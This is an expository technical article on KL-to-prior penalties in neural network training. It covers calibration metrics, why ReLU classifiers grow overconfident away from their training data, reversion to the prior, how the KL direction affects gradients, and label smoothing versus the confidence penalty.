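# KL-to-Prior Penalties and Overconfident Predictions Outside the Training Region

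## Predictive distributions, priors and KL divergence

A KL-to-prior penalty is a term added to a probabilistic model's loss function. It measures how far the model's prediction for an input is from a broad default distribution. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. Researchers add the penalty to keep predictions wide where the training data provide no evidence, because neural networks often make narrow, wrong predictions for inputs unlike any in their training set.

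### A gap in the data

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) isolated the problem with a small test in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They took a sine wave, added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and kept observations from only two separate bands of the input. A model fitted to these points must predict the output at an input between the bands.

A probabilistic model returns a predictive distribution p(y|x), the probabilities it assigns to the possible outputs y for a given input x. This distribution can represent the difference between a band and the gap, which a single number per input cannot do. For a classifier, it is a list of class probabilities that add up to one. For regression, where the output is a real number, it is commonly a Gaussian, and the network supplies the mean and sometimes the variance. The two bands make up the training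 region, the part of the input space where the training data give real evidence. The gap lies outside this region despite having data on both sides, because a curve that fits both bands can take many different paths between them. Foong and colleagues therefore ask for high uncertainty both far from all the data and between separated clusters.

Uncertainty in the gap has two sources. One is measurement noise, which affects observations everywhere and is called aleatoric because collecting more points would not shrink it. The other is epistemic uncertainty about the curve's path across the gap, which measurements there would reduce. The right prediction is about as wide as the noise inside the bands, where the points are dense, and should be much wider in the gap.

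Epistemic uncertainty is better understood as uncertainty that data from the right place would remove, although the common test is whether more data would remove it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the result of this test depends on where the data come from. Young's construction has two inputs, 0 and 1. Every training point is at 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. At 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything at 0. Adding more points at 0 therefore never reduces the uncertainty about the label at 1, but a single observation at 1 removes it. Young also covers the case where a small fraction η of the samples comes from input 1, and there the uncertainty at 1 barely changes until the sample size is on the order of 1/η. The sine wave is less extreme because a smooth curve cannot change much just beyond the edge of a band,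 but adding points in the bands still does little to reduce uncertainty in the middle of the gap.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not strict. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce noise that had looked irreducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them for. Researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty in terms of densities, information and variances, for example. This objection matters most when someone wants a separate number for each kind of uncertainty, which a penalty on the whole predictive distribution does not require.

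A network with a variance output can learn the noise level from the scatter of its training points, but Valdenegro-Toro (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* against expecting that estimate to hold outside the training set. In the gap, the learned noise level is itself an extrapolation.

### Scoring a predictive distribution

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Confidence here means the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. In regression, the same idea applies to intervals, so a 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten.

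Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a single number. One sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin Bₘ, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, calculates the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine predictions using five bins. The three most confident predictions have an average confidence of 0.867 and two of them are correct, so their bin adds 3/9 × |2/3 − 0.867| = 0.067. The other occupied bins add 0.028 and 0.010, for an ECE of 0.104.

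A classifier can have zero ECE even if its predictions don't distinguish one input from another, which matters for any method that moves predictions towards a default. Pavlovic gives the example of ten pictures, of which seven show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad. A classifier that returns "cat, 0.7" for every picture has an ECE of exactly zero.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) detects this. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so lower is better. An outcome with a predicted probability of 0.8 has an NLL of 0.22, and one with a predicted probability of 0.01 has an NLL of 4.61. If the constant classifier gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three animals, its average NLL on the ten pictures is 0.80. A classifier that picks the right animal every time with confidence 0.9 has a worse ECE, 0.10, but an NLL of only 0.11. Guo and colleagues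 cite the general result that expected NLL reaches its minimum only when the predictive distribution equals the true distribution of outputs given inputs.

For real-valued outputs, a probability density replaces the probability in the log loss, and narrow wrong predictions receive a very large loss. If the outcome lies 1.0 away from the predicted mean, the loss is 1.4 for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and 48.6 for one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

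ECE and NLL are averages over a test set, so they don't reflect a model's predictions on inputs outside that set. Two models that agree in the bands but differ in the gap get identical scores on any test set drawn from the bands. A low ECE on familiar data therefore does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. Guo and colleagues state that their methods for repairing calibration assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. When the data in use differ from the training data (distribution shift), the repair may no longer work. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) tentatively suggests that shifted test sets need a different correction because they are usually harder, with a larger share of errors.

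Foong and colleagues measured how large the discrepancy can be. For each input variable in standard regression datasets, they sorted the points by that variable, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. They scored predictions by average log-likelihood, which is NLL with the sign reversed, so higher is better. On the "naval" dataset, an ordinary network with one hidden layer scored 5.75 when the test points were a random sample, and the same kind of network scored −885.51 when the middle third was held out. These networks used the same noise variance for all inputs, so their predictions could not widen in the gap. But on a wine dataset the score was −0.98 under both splits. A gap does no harm when the outputs in the middle follow the pattern at the edges, but one cannot tell whether they do from a score on randomly chosen test points.

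*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared image classifiers and found that calibration worsened under shift, but the architectures that were best calibrated on familiar images were also best calibrated on shifted ones. Scores on familiar data are therefore some help in ranking architectures, but they don't limit how wrong the best-ranked one can be.

### KL divergence and the output prior

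KL divergence compares two distributions, P and Q, over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

For real-valued outputs, an integral replaces the sum. The KL divergence is the average extra NLL from predicting Q when outcomes follow P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions changes the answer. Take a yes-or-no question. A prior gives 0.5 to each answer, and a model gives 0.99 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no". Averaging over the prior gives

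KL(prior‖model) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61

and averaging over the model's own prediction gives

KL(model‖prior) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.64

If the model's probability for "yes" rises to 0.9999, KL(prior‖model) rises to 3.91, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches one. KL(model‖prior) reaches 0.69 and can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.693). The choice between them matters for training because their gradients behave differently. Authors disagree about which one to call "forward" and which "reverse", so it is safer to write out both arguments.

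The even split in this example is an output prior, a broad distribution over outputs that serves as the default prediction. For K classes, the usual choice gives each a probability of 1/K. The reason given in Valdenegro-Toro's notes is that the uniform distribution has the greatest entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. No uniform distribution exists over the whole real line, so a regression model needs a default with a centre and a scale. The common choice is a wide Gaussian, and the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and variance.

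The designer has to choose how wide to make the prior. If the designer first rescales the training outputs to mean zero and variance one, as Foong and colleagues did in their benchmark, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance covers roughly the range of outputs in the data. A much narrower prior would make even the fallback prediction overconfident. Equal class probabilities are also a choice. If seven in every ten pictures show cats, a prior of one third for each animal gives cats too low a probability, and a designer who trusts those frequencies might prefer 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

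### The Gaussian process as a standard of comparison

Some models return to their prior without any added penalty. The best known is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Before seeing data, the user chooses a mean function, often zero everywhere, and a covariance function, which sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) describes fitting the model as keeping, out of infinitely many possible functions, only those that match the observed points. The posterior is the distribution over the remaining functions, and the mean and variance of its prediction at any input have exact formulas.

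Those formulas depend on the covariance between the new input and each observed input, which decreases with distance under many common covariance functions. Close to the data, the covariance is large, so the predicted mean follows the observations and the variance falls to little more than the noise. Far from the data, the covariance is almost zero, so the predicted mean and variance stay close to their prior values. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes this return to the prior for the mean, and an illustration in *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2016) shows the variance growing back towards its prior value outside the range of the data.

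This return of a prediction to the output prior as the input moves away from the training data is called reversion to the prior. In the two-band case, the prediction is narrow in each band and widens across the gap. How much it widens depends on the size of the gap relative to the distance over which the covariance fades. A wide gap brings the middle almost all the way back to the prior, while a narrow one brings it only part of the way. Reversion guarantees only caution, because the width of the prior and the fading distance are assumptions that the user can get wrong.

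Exact Gaussian process predictions require inverting a matrix with one row per data point, so the computation grows with the cube of the dataset size and becomes a burden beyond a few thousand points. For neural networks, the Gaussian process is therefore mostly used as a reference for comparison. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses one that matches an infinitely wide network. Its exact predictions become more uncertain between two clusters of data, and approximations for finite networks that need less computation lose much of that increase.

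### Bayesian neural networks and the ELBO

A Bayesian neural network seeks the same behaviour by putting a probability distribution over its weights θ in place of a single value for each. Training on data D turns a prior p(θ) into a posterior p(θ|D), and the predictive distribution is the average of the network's predictions over that posterior. For networks of useful size nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference approximates it by the closest member q(θ) of a simpler family of distributions, where "closest" means the smallest KL(q(θ)‖p(θ|D)). In practice one finds q by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

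ELBO = Σₙ E_q[ ln p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) ] − KL(q(θ)‖p(θ))

The expected log-likelihood measures fit, and it is high when weights sampled from q give high probability to the observed outputs. The KL term penalizes q for moving away from the prior over weights. This prior differs from an output prior, which is a distribution over outputs.

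## What neural networks predict outside the training region without a penalty

A Gaussian process reverts to its prior without any added penalty. If ordinary neural networks did the same, a KL-to-prior term would be redundant. Two well-known results on this question are compatible, though they seem to disagree, because they concern inputs that are unfamiliar in different ways. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of classifiers assigns nearly all probability to a single class as an input moves far from the origin. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) finds that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often move towards one cautious default.

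### Confidence along a ray

The theorem covers networks built from linear layers and ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit f_k(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, e^{f_k} / Σ_r e^{f_r}. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the class with the larger logit a probability of 0.88, and a difference of 10 gives it 0.99995.

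Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards along a ray from the origin. The proof follows the logits along that ray:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is one affine function (linear plus a constant). The on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions.
2. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
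3. In that last region every logit is a straight line in α: f_k(αx) = α·s_k + a_k, where the slope s_k depends on the direction of x.
4. The class with the steepest slope takes the lead, and its lead over each other class grows in proportion to α. Its softmax probability therefore tends to 1.

A network with one input and two classes can become more confident as it moves away from its training data. Let the logits be f_A(x) = max(0, 2 − x) and f_B(x) = max(0, x), and let all the training points lie between 0 and 2. The classes tie at x = 1. Class B has a probability of 0.73 at x = 1.5 and 0.88 at x = 2, the edge of the training region. Beyond that point f_A is zero, so B's logit exceeds A's by x, and the probability of B rises to 0.993 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 10. Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfident classifiers, divides all logits by a constant, but the probability of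 B still approaches 1 as x grows. With a divisor of 2, it reaches 0.99995 at x = 20.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part in a region, and it leaves out the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues consider the requirement very weak for a normally trained network. A more serious limit is that the input must be free to grow. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and the paper therefore also measured the average confidence of four image classifiers after ordinary training:

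| Training images | Own test images | Images from another dataset | Smoothed random noise | Equal class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 0.654 (clothing) | 0.463 | 0.10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.732 (CIFAR-10) | 0.720 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.949 | 0.800 (SVHN) | 0.825 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.751 | 0.570 (SVHN) | 0.614 | 0.01 |

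In the third row, average confidence was 0.80 even though every prediction was wrong, because no house number belongs to a CIFAR-10 class. Confidence was still lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones in every row.

Hein and colleagues also multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for the MNIST network and between 8 and 28 for the others. After they clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, each network still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of them. So these networks can have very high confidence inside the pixel range too, at least on images built to produce it.

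Other kinds of input, such as time, have no such range. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the theorem to inputs in which only some coordinates grow. The fixed coordinates add a constant to each unit in the first layer, so the same proof applies. They trained a ReLU classifier on data from 2005 to 2008 to predict one of three disease stages from a brain scan and its date. Its ECE was 0.10 on test data from the same years, 0.52 on data from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on data from 2023 to 2025. The last figure is rough because it comes from 11 observations, while the 2016–2022 set has 92. The NLL in the two later periods was 1.51 and 1.67. Giving each stage a probability of one third always gives an NLL of ln 3, or 1.10, so the network did worse than that uniform forecast in both periods. A Bayesian treatment of the last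 layer lowered the ECE in those periods to 0.38 and 0.34.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, describe the underlying fault geometrically. A logit is the inner product of the input's last-layer features with the weights for a class, so confidence depends on the input's distance from the decision boundary, not from the training data. They also show that if the true label distribution outside the training region could be anything, the uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case loss there, under both log loss and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities). With three classes, the uniform prediction has a log loss of 1.10 whichever class is correct, while a prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a log loss of 2.30 if the class given 0.1 is correct.

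### Drift towards the best constant answer

Kang and colleagues compared predictions with the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network ignored its input. For cross-entropy, the usual NLL of a classifier, this is the distribution of the training labels. For a Gaussian NLL it is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the training outputs, and for squared error it is the mean alone. With either NLL, the optimal constant solution is close to what a designer might choose as an output prior. For a classifier, it matches the uniform distribution, the minimax choice of Liu and colleagues, only when the training classes are balanced.

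The experiments used eight training datasets and three losses, with convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for text. Some shifts were artificial, such as added noise or blur. Others came from real differences, such as sketches in place of photographs, or skin images from patients in another country. To measure the size of a shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the training inputs from the evaluation inputs, then averaged the probability it gave that each evaluation input came from the evaluation set. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. For the models with probabilistic outputs, they measured the distance from the default as KL(model‖constant), averaged over the evaluation set, which equals KL(model‖prior) when the prior is the constant answer.

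As the score rose, this distance fell, and the trend was similar across losses, architectures and kinds of shift. The Gaussian regression models are the most informative case because the variance they predicted rose as the shift grew, as the constant answer requires. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that all of a network's outputs shrink towards zero on strange inputs, which would also flatten a softmax.

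The text experiment is weaker evidence because, to enlarge the shift, the team kept only the shifted Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so part of the drift may come from this selection. The score is also flawed. Kang and colleagues point out that a subset of the training data with one unusual feature would get a high score, although the network would handle it well.

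Predictions can drift towards the default and still stop far short of it. Hein and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 0.949 on its own test images to 0.800 on house numbers. That fits the trend, but the default, which is the best constant answer for ten balanced classes, has a confidence of only 0.1.

### Why the features shrink

A layer of a network computes Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the vector of features from the previous layer, W is a weight matrix and b is a vector of biases, which do not depend on the input. Kang and colleagues measured the size of Wφ(x) on rotated digits and noisy photographs. In the later layers it shrank as the inputs moved further from the training data, and the shrinkage accumulated from layer to layer. This happens because training aligns the weights with a small number of directions that the training features occupy. Features of unfamiliar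 inputs lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying by W removes more of them.

With the input's contribution nearly gone, the biases determine the output. When the team set the input's contribution at a late layer to zero and computed the rest of the network, the output was close to the best constant answer. They saw similar patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and in networks with and without normalisation layers. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) gives independent evidence of the shrinkage. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with two last-layer features, house-number images ended up near the origin of the feature space.

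Their theory covers a simplified case, a two-class ReLU network with no biases except possibly one at the end, trained by gradient descent with tiny steps. In deep and wide networks of this kind, each weight matrix comes close to having rank one. The output is therefore small unless unfamiliar features line up with a single direction in every layer. The final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points nearest the decision boundary, so it matches the best constant prediction only if those points have about the same class balance as the whole training set.

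The exceptions fit the same mechanism. Kang and colleagues altered digit images with a standard adversarial attack, which makes small changes chosen to raise the network's loss. The altered images were easy to tell from ordinary ones, yet the network's features became larger and its predictions moved further from the constant answer. In a model that predicts age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved predictions closer to the constant answer, but adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away and raised the predicted ages. The suggested explanation is that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input can produce a strong response when it contains a feature the network relies on.

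### Choosing a cautious default

Whether reversion is safe depends on what the network reverts to. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a model may classify an image or abstain. The reward is +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained one model to predict the reward of each option by minimising squared error, then picked the option with the highest predicted reward. On the ten balanced classes of CIFAR-10, the best constant prediction of the reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, against 0 for abstaining, so a model that reverts to these constants abstains. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy has no such default, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data.

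On four image datasets, the two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the reward model abstained more often and earned more than the classifier, which almost never abstained. The comparison favours the reward model, since a user who knows the rewards could abstain whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.8, the break-even point. Kang and colleagues used a similar rule, calibrated on the shifted data, as an upper bound. They present the reward model to illustrate how the loss sets the default, and do not claim it is the best way to abstain.

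Language models add a complication because they have already learned a great deal before finetuning, the final round of training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, finetuned Llama 2 7B on questions, some of them outside the model's existing knowledge. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to these unfamiliar training questions were all B or C, in equal numbers. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. When the correct answers in training were spread evenly over all four letters, its predictions approached 25% each.

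In another experiment, the team replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. Putting the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions did not have this effect. So the model's default reply came from the training answers to unfamiliar questions, not from the overall mix of answers.

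### When a network falls back by itself

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, distinguish between networks that diverge outside the training region and networks that converge to a constant. They fitted networks with one hidden layer to y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Past x = 3, a ReLU network continues in a straight line with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27, but the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, flattened near 20 on one side of the training region and 23 on the other. Networks of GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers, usually diverged on both sides. One of them predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

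Rocha and colleagues limit the claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. They place the results of Kang and colleagues in a different regime, where a softmax, normalisation or a high-dimensional input keeps the output bounded. They also warn that converging to a plausible constant can be more dangerous than diverging, because it attracts less suspicion. This is true of a single predicted number, but a classifier that returns the label distribution at least shows its uncertainty.

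This division explains the regression results, but not the conflict between the two results on classifiers. The theorem of Hein and colleagues is about softmax outputs, which cannot exceed 1 and fail by approaching it. The relevant difference between the classifier results is the length of the input vector. Rotating, blurring or redrawing an image changes its pattern but leaves the pixel values in their normal range, while the theorem concerns inputs whose values grow. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies every logit by α. If an unfamiliar pattern reduces the features to a tenth of their usual size, making the input ten times as large restores that size.

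Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to mean zero and variance one for each input, limits the effect of the input vector's length. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that an infinitely wide ReLU network without it can produce arbitrarily large outputs after training on some datasets. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the average output over random starting weights has a finite bound for every dataset. The benefit also appeared in networks with 128 units per layer, trained on small proteins and tested on larger ones. These networks explained 50% of the variance in the target with layer normalisation and 31% without it.

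A network with bounded outputs can still make very confident predictions. For example, a classifier whose logits never differ by more than 10 can give one class a probability of 0.99995. Ziomek and colleagues also do not claim that bounded predictions are correct, since some data do follow a trend beyond the training region.

Without a penalty, a network is therefore most likely to fall back to a constant prediction when its input has many dimensions and ordinary magnitude, and contains little that the network learned to respond to. Even then, it usually moves only part of the way, and this makes it cautious only if the loss makes that constant prediction cautious. This fallback is unlikely when a quantity such as time goes beyond its training range, or when an unfamiliar input strongly activates learned features.

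Networks also fail in the gap between two bands of training data from a sine wave. With a one-dimensional input, a ReLU network bends its curve where the data require it, so it tends to cross the gap in a few straight pieces. A variance output may not widen the prediction there either, because the training loss does not make the variance rise between the bands.

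## The KL penalty on a prediction and how its direction matters

With a KL-to-prior penalty, the training loss also favours wide predictions:

loss = NLL + λ · KL

The KL penalty is either KL(prior‖model) or KL(model‖prior), considered first at a single input. Its weight λ sets the trade-off between fit and closeness to the prior. At λ = 0 only the fit counts, and as λ grows the best prediction approaches the prior.

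Several other terms in training losses look similar. Weight decay penalizes large network weights, whatever predictions they produce. A variational autoencoder compresses each example into a code and reconstructs the example from it, and its KL term acts on the distribution of codes, not outputs. The KL term in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models, as defined in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), does act on predictions, but it keeps them near those of the pre-trained model, so it can preserve that model's overconfidence.

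### The best prediction at a single input

Let t be the true distribution of the outcome at this input, π the output prior and p the model's prediction, each a list of class probabilities. The expected NLL is −Σ t·ln p. Adding λ · KL(prior‖model) gives

−Σ t·ln p + λ · Σ π·ln(π/p) = −Σ (t + λπ)·ln p + constant

The constant does not depend on the prediction. The weights t + λπ add up to 1 + λ, so dividing by 1 + λ turns them into a probability distribution. What remains is the expected NLL for outcomes drawn from that distribution, which is lowest when the prediction equals it. The best prediction is therefore a mixture:

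p = (t + λπ) / (1 + λ)

In effect, the penalty adds λ imaginary outcomes, drawn from the prior, for every real one. Suppose there are two classes with equal prior probabilities, and the label gives "yes" a probability of 1. The predicted probability of "yes" that minimizes the loss is then (1 + λ/2)/(1 + λ), which is 0.955 at λ = 0.1 and 0.75 at λ = 1.

KL(model‖prior) gives a different answer. With the same label and prior, and with p now the probability of "yes", the loss is

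−ln p + λ · [p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) + ln 2]

Its derivative with respect to p is −1/p + λ·ln(p/(1 − p)). The expression ln(p/(1 − p)) is logit(p), and with two classes it equals the difference between the network's two logits. Setting the derivative to zero gives

logit(p) = 1/(λp)

This equation has no simple closed solution, but a few rounds of trial and error solve it:

| λ | Best p with KL(prior‖model) | Best p with KL(model‖prior) |
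|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.99995 |
| 0.3 | 0.885 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.546 |

At large weights the direction hardly matters. At λ = 0.1, however, KL(model‖prior) leaves the prediction almost certain, and it takes λ = 0.34 to bring p down to 0.955. The two directions also give similar predictions when the outcome itself is noisy. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the best predictions are 0.773 with KL(prior‖model) and 0.778 with KL(model‖prior).

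### How hard each direction pulls

Training reaches the best prediction only if the gradient is large enough to move the network there. Let z be the difference between the two logits, so that p = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). For equal prior probabilities, KL(prior‖model) is −½·ln p − ½·ln(1 − p) − ln 2, and its derivative with respect to z is p − 1/2. The derivative of KL(model‖prior) with respect to p is z, so by the chain rule its derivative with respect to z is z·p(1 − p).

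| z | p | Gradient of KL(prior‖model) | Gradient of KL(model‖prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.493 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.500 | 0.00045 |

As the logit z grows, the gradient of KL(prior‖model) rises towards 1/2. The gradient of KL(model‖prior) peaks at about z = 1.5 and then falls towards zero, because a change in z barely alters a probability that is already close to one. At z = 10 it is about 1,100 times smaller than the gradient of KL(prior‖model).

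The direction of the KL matters most when a network is already overconfident at an unlabeled input. Both penalties are then minimized at p = 1/2 for any λ above zero, but they move the prediction there at very different speeds. If gradient descent with a step size of 1 acted on z directly, KL(prior‖model) would bring z from 10 down to 1 in about 20 steps, while KL(model‖prior) would need about 2,500. Training a real network updates its weights, not z, so these counts only illustrate the ratio between the two speeds.

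### Gaussian predictions

In regression the contrast is larger still. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The two divergences are

KL(prior‖model) = ln σ + (1 + μ²)/(2σ²) − 1/2

KL(model‖prior) = −ln σ + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

For a standard normal prior and a prediction with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, KL(prior‖model) is about 4,995 and KL(model‖prior) is about 4.1. KL(prior‖model) is large because it averages over outcomes that are typical under the prior, such as 1.0, which is a hundred predicted standard deviations from the mean. KL(model‖prior) averages over the model's narrow range, where the prior density is not small, so the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two standard deviations.

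The drawback of KL(prior‖model) is that it greatly distorts predictions where the data are good. In the noisy sine wave example, suppose the noise level is 0.1, λ = 0.1, and the curve crosses zero at a training input. The best Gaussian there under KL(prior‖model) has the mean and variance of the mixture, so its variance is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.32, three times the true noise. Under KL(model‖prior), the best standard deviation is 0.105.

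A related experiment shows the same trade-off when the penalty is on parameters instead of predictions. In *Rényi-Regularized Flow-Based Variational Inference for Bayesian Calibration*, Luweh Adjim Ngarti, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) penalized the divergence from the prior to the approximate posterior so that the approximation would cover two separate peaks. They chose this direction because it penalizes low density wherever the prior has mass. The share of runs that almost lost one peak fell from a half to a quarter, but two of the four measures of distance from the true posterior got worse. The experiment used eight random seeds, so this is suggestive at most. The choice of direction also arises for networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class probabilities.

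### Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are two common ways of limiting overfitting in classifiers. Both penalize the KL divergence between the prediction and a uniform prior over classes at every training input. Label smoothing takes a fraction ε of the probability away from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The confidence penalty subtracts the prediction's entropy, multiplied by a weight, from the loss. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) showed in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* that the two methods use opposite directions of the KL divergence.

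The sign of the label-smoothing term needs care. Writing u for the uniform distribution, the loss with smoothed labels is

(1 − ε)·NLL − ε·Σ u·ln p

The definition of KL divergence gives −Σ u·ln p = KL(u‖p) + ln K. Substituting this and dividing by 1 − ε produces

NLL + ε/(1 − ε) · KL(u‖p) + constant

So label smoothing is equivalent to adding a KL(prior‖model) penalty to the loss with weight λ = ε/(1 − ε). The common setting ε = 0.1 gives λ = 0.11. Pereyra and colleagues (2017) print a minus in front of the KL term, which must be an error. A minus would reward distance from the uniform distribution, and because KL(u‖p) has no upper limit, the loss could decrease without bound as the probabilities of the wrong classes approached zero. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, give the formula with a plus and call the 2017 notation imprecise.

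The confidence penalty subtracts λ times the entropy of the model's prediction p from the loss. That entropy equals ln K − KL(p‖u), where u is the uniform prior over the K classes, so the penalty adds λ · KL(p‖u) to the loss, up to a constant.

Pereyra and colleagues tested both on six benchmarks, in most cases on top of dropout, which switches off random units during training:

| Benchmark | Score | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
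|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | error, % | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10 images | error, % | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 |
| Penn Treebank text | perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English–German translation | BLEU (higher is better) | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT speech | phoneme error, % | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| Wall Street Journal speech | word error, % | 14.2 | 11.3 | 12.7 |

The gains are clear in speech and text prediction. The MNIST differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty, and the translation differences disappear with dropout. Of the metrics, only perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per word, depends on the predicted probabilities, and none of the six tests used inputs from outside the training distribution. The results are evidence that the penalties reduce overfitting, but they do not show whether the penalties make predictions more cautious on unfamiliar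 inputs.

The best weights in experiments fit the gradient calculation, except on CIFAR-10. The best smoothing fraction was usually 0.1, while the best weight for the confidence penalty was 1.0 on MNIST and TIMIT, 2.0 on Penn Treebank, 2.5 on translation and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. When Meister and colleagues searched the weights more finely on translation, the advantage of one direction over the other mostly disappeared. On a small German–English dataset, the BLEU score was 35.7 without a penalty, 37.2 with label smoothing and 37.5 with the confidence penalty. They also found that the trained model's average entropy predicts its score well, whichever divergence raised the entropy. They still recommend the confidence penalty, because the label smoothing penalty becomes infinite if the model gives any word zero probability.

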